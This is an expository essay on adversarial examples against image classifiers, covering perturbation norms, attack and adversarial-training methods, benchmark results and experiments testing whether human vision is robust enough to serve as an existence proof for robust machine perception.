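# Human vision as an existence proof that robust perception is achievable

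## Adversarial examples and how their size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a recognition system give a wrong answer. The best-known examples are photographs. In one case, a program correctly labels a picture as a school bus, but labels it an ostrich after an attacker changes the pixel values so slightly that most people cannot see the difference and still see a bus. Researchers have known about this weakness in deep neural networks since 2013 and have reduced it but not eliminated it. Some of them argue that because human vision withstands such changes, robust perception must be possible, and engineers can hope to build it. Judging that argument requires knowing what counts as an adversarial example, how large a change the attacker may make, and how far machines have already come.

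### How a small change switches the answer

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers and outputs one label from a fixed set. For a color picture, the numbers are the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel, here scaled from 0 to 1. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most experiments in this field, has 1,000 labels in its standard version. A neural network computes a score for each label through many layers of arithmetic and outputs the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers used in that arithmetic, to lower a loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

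The calculus that shows how each parameter affects the loss works equally well for the pixels. Anyone who has the network can hold its parameters fixed and compute, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would make the loss larger. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turned this into a search. Given an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces the wrong label:

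$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r)=l \text{ and } x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

where $m$ is the number of pixel values. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network. They minimized a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for the wrong label, and tuned the weight until the altered image took that label. For every image they tried, on every network, they found a change that was hard to see. One set of pictures became notorious: AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labeled all of them "ostrich", after changes averaging 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is less than two of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file records brightness.

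Random noise reduces accuracy far less than optimized changes do. Szegedy and colleagues also worked with MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. When they added random noise so strong that a person could hardly read the digits, about half still got the right label. Changes about one sixteenth that size, optimized against a particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable to these examples mainly because they are close to linear. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' nonlinearity, or overfitting to the training images. To see roughly how linearity could be the cause, suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, and that all the weights have the same size $w$, some positive and some negative. Shifting every value by 0.01 in the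 direction that raises the score increases it by about $1{,}505w$. If each value instead shifts by 0.01 up or down at random, most contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by about $3.9w$. Both shifts change the picture by the same amount, but the optimized one moves the score about 388 times as far.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, adopt an earlier definition by Ian Goodfellow and co-workers, in which an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". They reject two common definitions, that the change must be invisible or that human and machine must disagree about the picture, because either would rule out adversarial examples for people. A change that alters what a person sees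 is visible, and human judgment cannot deviate from itself. People can still be mistaken about questions whose answers don't depend on what anyone thinks, such as whether a number is prime, and in a hurry they would probably get many of these wrong.

Real cases support the looser definition. In one widely reproduced example, a network labels a panda as a gibbon after a change smaller than a single brightness step, which is too small for a standard 8-bit image file to store. At the other extreme, a printed patch in plain view makes classifiers label an image as a toaster. The patch itself looks somewhat like a toaster.

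Mistakes are harder to define for pictures. A photograph with a perturbation added is no longer a photograph of any real scene, so it has no obvious correct label. As a working rule, Elsayed and colleagues take the true class to be the label people give to the clean image the attacker started with. This assumes that the change is too small to move the picture into another class, which is safe for tiny changes but less so for larger ones. A large enough change can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and a system that then answers "dog" is correct.

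### Two norms and a scale

Two measures of size are in general use. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes, one for each pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, and the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance carried over to many dimensions:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

The perturbation budget, usually written $\epsilon$, is the largest perturbation the attacker may make, as measured by the chosen norm. Researchers mostly give L-infinity budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to four brightness steps.

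A color image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount $\epsilon$, the change has an L-infinity size of $\epsilon$ and an L2 length of $\epsilon\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about $388\epsilon$. A change of 0.01 to every value has an L2 length of about 3.9. On an image of this size, a change of 32/255, the budget in the main experiment of Elsayed and colleagues, has an L2 length of about 48.7, and the changes in AlexNet's ostrich examples have a length of about 2.5. For an L-infinity budget, the result is a maximum, since the L2 length is shorter whenever some values change by less than the budget allows.

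*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) gives some reference points on the same scale, including an estimate of how much random change leaves human recognition intact.

| Change to a 224 × 224 color image | L2 length |
|---|---|
| One pixel turned from black to white | 1.73 |
| Every value changed by 0.01 | 3.9 |
| Every value changed by 4/255 | 6.1 |
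| Random change that people tolerate (estimate) | up to 30 |
| Every value changed by 32/255 | 48.7 |
| Distance between two typical ImageNet photographs | about 130 |
| Greatest possible distance (all black to all white) | about 388 |

The two norms permit different changes to an image. An L2 budget of 30 lets an attacker shift every value by about 20 brightness steps, or turn 300 of the 50,176 pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 rules out both, because no value can change by more than 4 steps.

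Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Raising every value by 0.1 makes a picture slightly brighter and has an L2 length of almost 39, about the same as adding a white square 22 pixels wide to a black image. L2 length also depends on image size, so an L2 budget means little without knowing the resolution. On the 32 × 32 pictures of CIFAR-10, another common test set, a change of 4/255 to every value has an L2 length of only 0.87.

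### How attackers find the change

In a white-box attack the attacker knows all of the target's parameters and can compute exactly how the loss responds to each pixel. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which Gaziv and colleagues write as

$$\delta_{k+1}=\text{Proj}_\epsilon\big(\delta_k+\eta\,\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta_k),y)\big)$$

From the current change $\delta_k$, the attacker takes a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that most raises the loss for the correct label $y$. If the result exceeds the budget, the attacker replaces it with the nearest change that fits. The attacker then repeats the process. Gaziv and colleagues ran 200 steps for their smallest budget and 2,000 for their largest. To push the image toward a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces $y$ with that label and lowers the loss instead.

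Most benchmarks now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, under which standard models lose most of their accuracy. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes one undefended ResNet-50 for comparison. It correctly classifies 76.52% of clean ImageNet images, but 0.00% when they are attacked with a budget of 4/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes an image classifier well behaved, used weaker attacks in its main tests because AutoAttack left nearly every model without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, too low to tell the models apart.

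A transfer attack doesn't require access to the target system. The attacker computes the change on another system and then tries it on the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that this works even between networks that had no training images in common. In their digit experiments, examples built against one small network caused a similar but larger one to err 6.6% of the time, and examples built against the larger network caused the smaller one to err 20.3% of the time. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either. Later researchers made transfer more likely by optimizing a single change against several networks at once, since a change that works on five is more likely to work on a sixth.

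An attacker who cannot inspect the target computes such a change on a stand-in, called a surrogate model. Every attack on human vision needs a surrogate, because nobody can read off the parameters of a brain. Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks together, each behind an added layer that blurs the picture toward its edges, roughly as the eye does. A failed attack does not prove that the target is robust, because the surrogate may resemble it too little. Comparisons between people and machines are also easy to get wrong, because a white-box attack on a machine is a much harder test than a transfer attack on a person. Gaziv and colleagues allowed for this by also testing each altered image on a second network of the same design, trained separately from a different random start.

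### Adversarial training and where robust models stand

The main defense is to train on attacked images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, give the standard formula:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The inner part is an attack that finds, for each training image $x$ with label $y$, the change within the budget that most increases the current network's loss. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on those attacked images. The two alternate throughout training, so the attacks change as the network does. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried a version on digits, though they reported fewer errors on ordinary test images, below 1.2% compared with 1.6% for a comparable network. Adversarial training is slower than ordinary training because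 every step includes an attack. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes 3 to 30 times as long.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares four strong robust models with people. All four were adversarially trained at 4/255, and the table gives their accuracy on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Model | Clean images | Under AutoAttack at 4/255 |
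|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The best of them, Swin-L, loses a little over a fifth of its correct answers when images are changed by an L2 distance of at most 6.1, which is less than a twentieth of the distance between two typical photographs. Changes of this kind hardly affect people.

RobustBench lists no newer model that does better. Croce and colleagues test on 5,000 pictures and give the same Swin-L 59.56%, a difference that chance in a 1,000-picture sample could explain. Their top ImageNet entry reaches 59.68%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that, as of July 2026, the most recent model in the ranking dated from 2024. Bunzel's top ImageNet entry, a modified Swin-L, scores 62.12% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench now lists that model at 58.92%, probably because someone has since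 found a better attack on it. Any such score is an upper bound on robustness, because a stronger attack could lower it.

Robust models also do worse on clean pictures. The 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel examined were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on them than the same architectures with ordinary training.

Scale helps with both problems. Wang and colleagues trained a network of about a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images, using roughly 15 times the compute of the previous best result. To save compute, they used small pictures and weak attacks for most of the training, then full-size pictures and stronger attacks for a short final stage. The network classifies 83.9% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, well above anything on RobustBench's list. It also classifies 70.4% correctly under L2 attacks of length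 2, although it wasn't trained on L2 attacks. Even so, attacks at 4/255 make it misclassify about 15% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

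## The argument from human vision, premise by premise

Elsayed and colleagues tested adversarial examples on people because, they argued, either result would guide engineers. If researchers knew for certain that the brain withstands some kind of attack, they would have an "existence proof for a similar mechanism" in machines. An existence proof shows that something is possible by producing an actual case of it. If adversarial examples can fool the brain too, researchers should perhaps stop concentrating on robust models and design systems that stay secure even if some components are not robust.

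The two conditionals differ in strength. Robust human vision would prove that robust perception is possible, but a failure of human vision wouldn't prove it impossible, because other systems can succeed where people fail, as calculators do at long division. If human vision turned out to be easy to fool, engineers would lose their best example of robust perception, and whether it is achievable would again be an open question. Both conditionals also concern a particular class of attack, so people could resist changes of one size and still be fooled by larger ones.

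The first conditional follows an older pattern, in which people show that something can be done and machines later do it. Elsayed and colleagues point out that before any program could recognize objects, researchers supposed that one could be built because the brain does it, and they were right. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) describe a more recent case in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* In an early comparison, people still identified 50 to 60% of objects under visual noise so strong that all three networks did no better than chance at choosing among 16 categories. By 2021, networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy across 17 sets of distorted or otherwise unusual pictures, and two of them surpassed it, though none came near people on blurred ones.

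### The premises and who accepts them

Written out, the argument for robustness has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human vision has property R: small changes to an image do not change what people recognize in it.
2. Human vision is a physical process.
3. What one physical process does, another can be built to do.
4. So a system with property R can be built.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Most of the disagreement is about the first.

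Stanislav Fort accepts this premise without reservation in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024). He argues that no small modification exists that would make a person take a cat for a rocket, even if an attacker could compute derivatives through the brain as easily as through a network. Wichmann and Geirhos believe much the same but call it a conjecture. They give the example of a photograph of bananas that a standard network labels a crocodile after an attacker changes each pixel value by at most 0.01. They think no change of that size could make a person say "crocodile", but add that, strictly speaking, nobody knows.

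Both claims are weaker than R because they only rule out an attacker steering people to an arbitrary, absurd answer. R also rules out a nudge from "wolf" to "husky", which would be enough for many purposes.

Others endorse the premise with qualifications. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, write that people seem to be robust classifiers with a low but nonzero error rate. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, call human accuracy under L2 attack very good, "albeit imperfect". Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes the existence argument most explicitly. Some researchers had proposed that a classifier must give up accuracy on ordinary images to become robust, and Borji answers that human vision proves that both are achievable at once.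 He concedes that people fail under extreme rotation, scaling or blur.

Some researchers doubt that human vision is so robust. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) call primate vision the "gold standard" of robust perception, but argue from recordings in monkeys that the belief in its superior robustness may be mistaken. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of Elsayed's, reported in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* that subtle perturbations bias people's choices by 2 to 3%, and warned that the brain may be open to stronger manipulation.

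None of these writers defends the second premise, presumably because they expect no one to deny it. On the third, Fort states a "fundamental belief that machines can (eventually) do anything". Borji thinks existing network architectures may be unable to solve the problem at all, and that a robust machine may need building blocks that nobody uses yet. In its weakest form, the third premise is hard to dispute, since an exact physical duplicate of a person's visual system would see as that person does. But engineers don't want to build a duplicate brain, and how useful the conclusion is to them depends on what "built" means.

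### Why the "proof" is inductive

Write $f(x)$ for the label an observer gives to image $x$. Taken literally, property R at budget $\epsilon$ is

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{for every image } x \text{ and every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

No observer who uses more than one label can satisfy this. Suppose we turn a digital photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog by changing one pixel value at a time, one brightness step at a time. Somewhere along the way, the observer gives different labels to two neighboring pictures, which differ by one step in one value. R fails for both pictures at any budget of 1/255 or more.

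Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a much stronger result and apply it to people. For any classifier, and any class that contains no more than half of all possible images, a small change can move nearly every image in the class out of it. For 8-bit color images of 224 × 224 pixels, their formula implies that more than 99% of the class lies within an L2 distance of about 6.3 of an image outside it, which is roughly the distance produced by changing every value by 4/255. To apply the theorem to people, they describe a room in which a person labels pictures on a monitor and a stored record ensures that the same picture always gets the same label. If the person leaves at least half of all possible images unlabeled because they look like static, small changes can turn most of the labeled images into unlabeled ones. The theorem holds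 for any observer, but it gives every possible image equal weight, and photographs are a tiny share of those images. A person who never erred on an altered photograph would therefore not contradict it. That person could refute only Dai and Gifford's broader conclusion that no computer vision system can be robust to small perturbations, and only if they mean it to cover photographs.

R therefore needs a restriction to the kind of images people actually meet, and some allowance for failure. It also needs a link to the truth. A program that answers "dog" to every picture never changes its answer, so it satisfies R perfectly and is useless. The definition that Pal and colleagues use handles all of this. With $y$ for the true class and $\alpha$ for the tolerated share of failures, it requires

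$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big(\text{there is a } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon \text{ and } f(x+\delta)\ne y\big)\le\alpha$$

where the probability runs over natural images. For Swin-L, the best of the four robust models compared earlier, $\alpha$ at a budget of 4/255 is at least 37.7%. The first premise then says that for people it is close to zero.

Even this version treats the observer as a function, but a person's answers vary from one occasion to the next and depend on what the person has just seen, as Wichmann and Geirhos note. One can define $f(x)$ as the majority answer, but people do not all agree on unusual images. Reznik and colleagues asked 60 people to choose between two labels for each of a set of images designed to make robust models disagree. An individual's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time. A changed answer on such an image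 may have nothing to do with the perturbation.

The claim that "there is a $\delta$" raises a larger difficulty. To prove that an even prime exists, one names the number 2 and checks it. Human vision is just as easy to name, but nobody can check it, because the property covers every permitted change to almost every photograph, and experimenters have shown people only a tiny sample of those changes. One failure is enough to show that a photograph is vulnerable, but however many changes people withstand, an untried one might still fool them. The "proof" therefore rests on an induction from the changes people have withstood to all the changes they might meet.

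The older argument about object recognition did not have this weakness, because recognizing objects means being right about most pictures, and a random sample of pictures is a fair test of that. A random sample of perturbations measures only average performance, whereas an attacker picks the worst perturbation. If a person identifies 1,000 randomly altered photographs without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that their error rate is below about 0.3%, but only for changes drawn at random in the same way.

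The gap between adversarial and random changes is enormous because images have so many dimensions. Suppose a flat boundary between "cat" and "dog" lies at an L2 distance of 5 from some photograph. An attacker who knows the right direction needs a change of length 5. A random change of length 30 is spread over 150,528 dimensions, so it typically moves the picture only $30/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.08, toward or away from the boundary. Its chance of crossing is less than 1 in $10^{900}$.

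*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) cites proofs that the gap is of this order for some families of classifiers. For these classifiers, the smallest harmful change shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, while tolerance of random noise stays fixed. Gaziv and his co-workers estimate that people tolerate random changes of length up to about 30. A classifier with flat boundaries could tolerate that much noise and still misclassify an image after a change of length 0.08, which is far less than turning one pixel from black to white. Human vision is very unlikely to be that fragile, but its resistance to random noise can't rule this out.

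The serious tests of people and monkeys use attacks computed on a surrogate model, which find effective perturbations far better than random search does. These tests still underestimate vulnerability because, as Guo and colleagues explain about their own recordings, an attack designed with an imperfect model of the brain gives only a lower bound on what an attack designed with a perfect model could do.

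### What follows if human vision is robust

Even if the first premise is true, "R can be built" might mean any of several things, and most of them need support beyond that premise.

| Conclusion | What it needs beyond a robust human observer |
|---|---|
| Some physical system can be robust | Nothing |
| A digital computer can be robust | A program can reproduce what the visual system does |
| A system that attackers can copy and query can be robust | Human robustness does not depend on attackers' ignorance of the brain |
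| Present training methods can produce a robust system | Evidence about those methods |
| Someone can build one at an acceptable cost | Evidence about costs |

Bubeck and colleagues similarly list four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, the data would suffice but the computation is intractable, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They cite human vision as evidence against only the first.

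Showing that robust perception exists is still useful, because some theorems seem to rule it out. Fawzi and colleagues assume that natural images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a list of random numbers into a picture and changes the picture only slightly when the numbers change slightly. If the list is long, then for any classifier, most images lie very close to one that it labels differently. They accept that either small perturbations can fool people too, or natural images do not come from such a generator. If human vision is robust, the assumption about images is false, but the theorem still holds. In the reviews of the paper that NeurIPS published (2018), one reviewer doubted that the result explains real failures. A smooth generator of faces also produces blends of two people's faces, which confuse people too, and the theorem's bound may come from those blends.

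Pal and colleagues reconcile human robustness with the impossibility theorems by proving that a robust classifier can exist only if the images of at least one class are concentrated, meaning that nearly all of them fall within an exponentially small part of the space of possible images. The impossibility theorems rule out robust classifiers only when images are more spread out. If people are robust, natural photographs are probably concentrated, and classifiers should exploit that. Their general result shows that robust classifiers exist for well-separated, concentrated classes, but it doesn't show how to find them.

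These writers would contest little in the step from "some physical system" to a digital computer. Part of what protects people may even be simple to copy. The eye resolves fine detail only near the center of gaze, so a perturbation that depends on fine detail elsewhere would have no effect on perception. A program can blur its input in the same way, although an attacker who knows about the blur will look for changes that survive it.

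The argument is most likely to fail at its claim about copying and querying. Nobody can mount a white-box attack on a person, because there is no file to steal, and people are hard to query because they answer slowly, get tired and remember earlier pictures. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi and colleagues (2018) observe that a classifier that has adversarial examples may still be safe in practice, because its workings are too obscure or computing them is too hard. Human vision could be safe for the same reason. If so, a perfect digital copy of it would lose that protection as soon as attackers obtained the file.

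Strictly, R rules out this worry. If a system has R, no harmful change exists, whatever the attacker knows, and a faithful copy of the system would also have R. Fort holds exactly this view. Observation directly supports only a weaker claim, that attackers without access to anyone's brain have not found small changes that make people see crocodiles. That claim doesn't help a company that publishes its model or lets strangers query it a million times.

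The human case gives no information about present training methods, because human vision did not come from them. A child learns from moving images seen through two eyes while acting in the world, with a brain already shaped by evolution. The methods have to be judged on their own results, which are mixed. Bubeck and colleagues reported in 2018 that the best defense on CIFAR-10 was below 50% accuracy under small L-infinity attacks. By 2024 the best result was barely above 70%, compared with about 100% on clean images (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). Robust models also still classify images differently from people. When Reznik and colleagues gave their images to 17 further robust models, the models matched an individual participant's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while another participant matched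 it 81.3% of the time.

Bubeck and colleagues show why more time might not produce the missing algorithm. They construct an artificial task that a simple program learns easily from clean examples. A robust classifier for the task exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify one. Yet no efficient algorithm can find it if the algorithm learns only from statistical averages over the data, as most known learning methods do, including the usual training of neural networks. It is not known whether recognizing photographs resembles this task. Human vision shows that some process produced whatever robustness people have, but that process took hundreds of millions of years and doesn't show how much time or computation an engineer would need.

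### A glance or a whole observer

Laboratory tests of human vision exclude much of what people usually have in mind when they call it robust, such as the ability to step closer, look again and remember what was there a moment ago. Wichmann and Geirhos show each picture for only 200 milliseconds, about a single fixation of the eye, and follow it at once with a noise pattern that interferes with feedback from later stages of the brain. Elsayed and colleagues impose similar limits to make the comparison with networks fairer. Their networks process one static image in a single forward pass, while the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones and the eyes explore a scene in rapid jumps.

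If the existence proof rests on what people see in a single glance, its conclusion concerns the image classifiers that engineers already build, which label one picture at a time. Everyday experience then hardly counts as evidence, because people rarely see things in only one glance. If the proof rests on the whole observer, everyday experience does count, but the conclusion concerns a different machine, with moving cameras, memory and time to reconsider. The definition of R would have to change for that machine, because its input is a stream of views and an attacker has to fool it on all of them together. Borji suspects that feedback may be the most important thing that present networks lack, and that eye movements may matter as well. If he is right, a whole observer could be robust while no single-picture classifier ever is. Evidence from the whole observer doesn't establish that image classifiers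 can be robust.

A whole observer can also decline to answer. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier allowed to say "I don't know" may escape their impossibility theorems, because it no longer has to label every possible image. An attacker can still push images into the "don't know" region. A border guard who is unsure can take a few more seconds to see the passport again, but a driverless car approaching a junction may not have that time.

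## How well people resist images made to fool machines

To measure how robust people are, experimenters show them altered images and count their mistakes, which requires a correct label for each image. In collections such as ImageNet, the labels come from people who looked at the images. If experimenters also label the altered images by what people see in them, human vision is perfectly robust by definition.

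*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines a function $O$ that gives the true class of any image, or a "garbage" mark if the image fits no class. An observer $f$ errs on an altered image $x'$ when $f(x')\ne O(x')$. For handwritten digits, the paper uses human labeling as $O$, which is a sensible way to test networks. In a test of people, however, $f$ and $O$ would be the same function, so no answer could count as an error.

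To test whether an altered image fools people, researchers need a correct answer that doesn't come from the responses being tested. There are three ways to get one. Elsayed and colleagues, like most researchers in machine vision, use the label the image had before it was altered. A second method compares the answers of one person, or of someone in a hurry, with those of a panel that has unlimited time. This treats the panel as always right, so a change that permanently misleads everyone never counts as an error. Borji proposes letting experts or accurate physical measurements determine the answer, rather than the average viewer, which makes the true class a fact about the photographed object.

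Judging answers by what the object really is works well for attacks on physical objects. A doctored speed-limit sign still stands for the limit that the authorities set, regardless of what drivers read on it. This standard works less well for digital edits. If someone pastes a crocodile over a photograph of bananas, the objects photographed were bananas, but a viewer who says "crocodile" has not misperceived the edited image.

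### When a change makes a different picture

Scoring by the original label can also mark correct answers wrong when edits are large. Tramèr and colleagues alter a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways, each with an L2 length of 19. One adds random noise that people cannot see, and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple. An observer who answers "pineapple" for the second image is right, but would be scored wrong because the original label is "goldfinch".

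They therefore distinguish two ways to fail within a budget $\epsilon$:

$$\text{sensitivity: } f(x+\delta)\ne f(x) \text{ while } O(x+\delta)=O(x)$$

$$\text{invariance: } f(x+\delta)=f(x) \text{ while } O(x+\delta)\ne O(x)$$

The familiar adversarial example is a sensitivity failure, in which a network changes its answer although the true class has not changed. A network can also keep the same answer when the true class does change, which is called an invariance failure. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a network trained to ignore changes of that size still answers "3".

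Tramèr and colleagues tested how often limited changes to an image change the label people give it. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program searched for the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original toward it as far as a set limit allowed. Forty people then labeled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an L-infinity limit of 0.4, meaning that no pixel could change by more than 102 of 255 brightness steps, the program succeeded on 37 of the 100 digits. When one of the researchers made the edits by hand within the same limit, 88% succeeded.

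They then tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate on MNIST under any change within that budget. It gave the original label to 96% of the program's altered digits, but its labels matched what the forty people saw on only 63% of them, and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no permitted change alters the true label. An undefended network agreed with people more often than any of the robust ones did.

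A better measure of size would not easily solve the problem. If a distance measure always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, one could classify any picture perfectly by finding its nearest labeled neighbor. Building such a measure is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

Scoring by the original label can even make a network look far more robust than people. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by changing an image by at least a set amount while keeping the network's answer correct. On CIFAR-10, a network still gave every picture its original label, with nearly full confidence, after changes of L2 length 16, which is about the size of the image content itself. The pictures had by then turned into colored noise, and a second network, which had no part in the attack, got about half of them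 right. People did badly in a pilot, but it had only five participants, so most of the evidence that the pictures are unrecognizable comes from networks standing in for people.

Human robustness is therefore meaningful only at perturbation budgets too small to put a new object in the picture. That limit depends on the kind of image. A digit has only a few strokes, so changing twenty pixels can turn it into a different digit. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class.

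### The pictures that beat the best CIFAR-10 network

By convention, attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether the original labels still fit pictures changed within that limit. They ran AutoAttack on all 10,000 test pictures against their own network, the most robust on that benchmark at the time, and it still classified 7,371 correctly. Three members of the research group and GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, then labeled the remaining 2,629 attacked pictures and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high.

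The human accuracy usually quoted from this study, 90.46%, covers all 10,000 pictures, but the raters saw only 2,629 of them. The figure assumes that people would get all of the other 7,371 right. It implies that people were right about 64% of the time on the pictures the raters saw, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

People would have made some of those errors without the attack. They also labeled the clean versions, and their accuracy on the attacked ones was about 25% lower, so they must have mislabeled more than a tenth of the clean pictures. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the ones that fool a strong network are probably harder than average.

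Bartoldson and colleagues call a picture valid if two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 pictures, 727 were invalid. In about 39% of the invalid pictures, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network because the attack had drawn recognizable features of another animal or object, so that a horse could look like a dog. The rest showed nothing clear. Without the 727 invalid pictures, estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%. The rule itself causes much of that rise, because it removes pictures that people got wrong.

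Whether people failed this test depends on which labels count as correct. By the original labels, people are wrong on nearly 10% of attacked pictures, compared with 26% for the network, and the first premise is false for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. By the judgment of unhurried viewers, the attack turned some pictures into pictures of dogs, and people recognized the dogs correctly. The second standard is fairer to people, and to a network that gives the same answer. The distinction wouldn't matter to an attacker, because everyone who looks at such a picture now gives the answer the attacker wanted.

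Three raters are very few, and all of them knew they were looking at attacked pictures. The attack also targeted a network, and people might do worse against an attack that targeted them. Gaziv and his co-workers found that attacks on robust models, like the one attacked here, mislead people more than attacks on standard models do. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an even less formal test at the same budget. People at a university lecture saw some attacked pictures with a short list of possible answers, and agreed with the attacker's target label.

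### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos call their claim about the bananas the "crocodile conjecture", and it covers a smaller change. They let each pixel value change by at most 0.01, which is about two and a half brightness steps and less than a third of the CIFAR-10 budget. They describe an experiment that could refute the conjecture, in which people look straight at the altered picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". They do not say how many "crocodile" answers would refute it, but a majority seems the natural threshold.

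They are confident because people recognize objects mainly by shape, and a tiny perturbation cannot move an object's outline much. When researchers showed people and networks pictures with the shape of a cat and the surface texture of an elephant, people almost always answered "cat", while networks trained on ImageNet mostly went by the texture. Borji adds that an edge-detection program finds almost the same outlines in a picture before and after a small attack.

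People make visual mistakes, but Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish these from adversarial examples. Some photographs are just hard, including those in a well-known collection misleadingly named "Natural Adversarial Examples". Other images are ambiguous, like the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. Visual illusions depend on a particular arrangement, like that of the wire-frame Necker cube, which seems to flip between two orientations. An attacker can make an adversarial example by slightly changing almost any picture, but no one knows how to turn an ordinary holiday photograph into an illusion that way.

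Borji also points out that a good illusion takes great skill to design, while an attacker can often fool a network with a single step along its gradient. The comparison is a little unfair, because a designer of illusions has no gradient to follow. If someone could compute derivatives through a brain, illusions might also be easy to make.

The conjecture allows for small changes that push people toward similar categories, and its general form also allows for many individual failures. In their summary, Wichmann and Geirhos deny that a tiny change can turn *any* picture into *any* other category for people. Swin-L meets that standard under the usual attacks at 4/255, since it still classifies about 62% of photographs correctly, but no one would call it secure. The bananas are one convincing case, and CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255 show how much depends on the size of the allowed change and the size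 of the picture.

### A small bias in what people choose

Very small perturbations have some effect on people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested for this with a more sensitive method than asking what a picture shows. They used six networks together to compute perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps. People recruited online saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat.

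| Experiment | The two versions | Average bias (95% confidence interval) | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (389 people) | One pushed toward the photograph's own class, one pushed away from it | 3 to 5 points above 50% | The perturbation may just sharpen or blur the object |
| 3 (396 people) | One pushed toward a wrong class, one with the same perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points | People may pick the more distorted picture, though a control experiment showed that they did not choose on that basis |
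| 4 (389 people) | Each pushed toward a different wrong class | 5 to 7 points | People may interpret an odd question in different ways |

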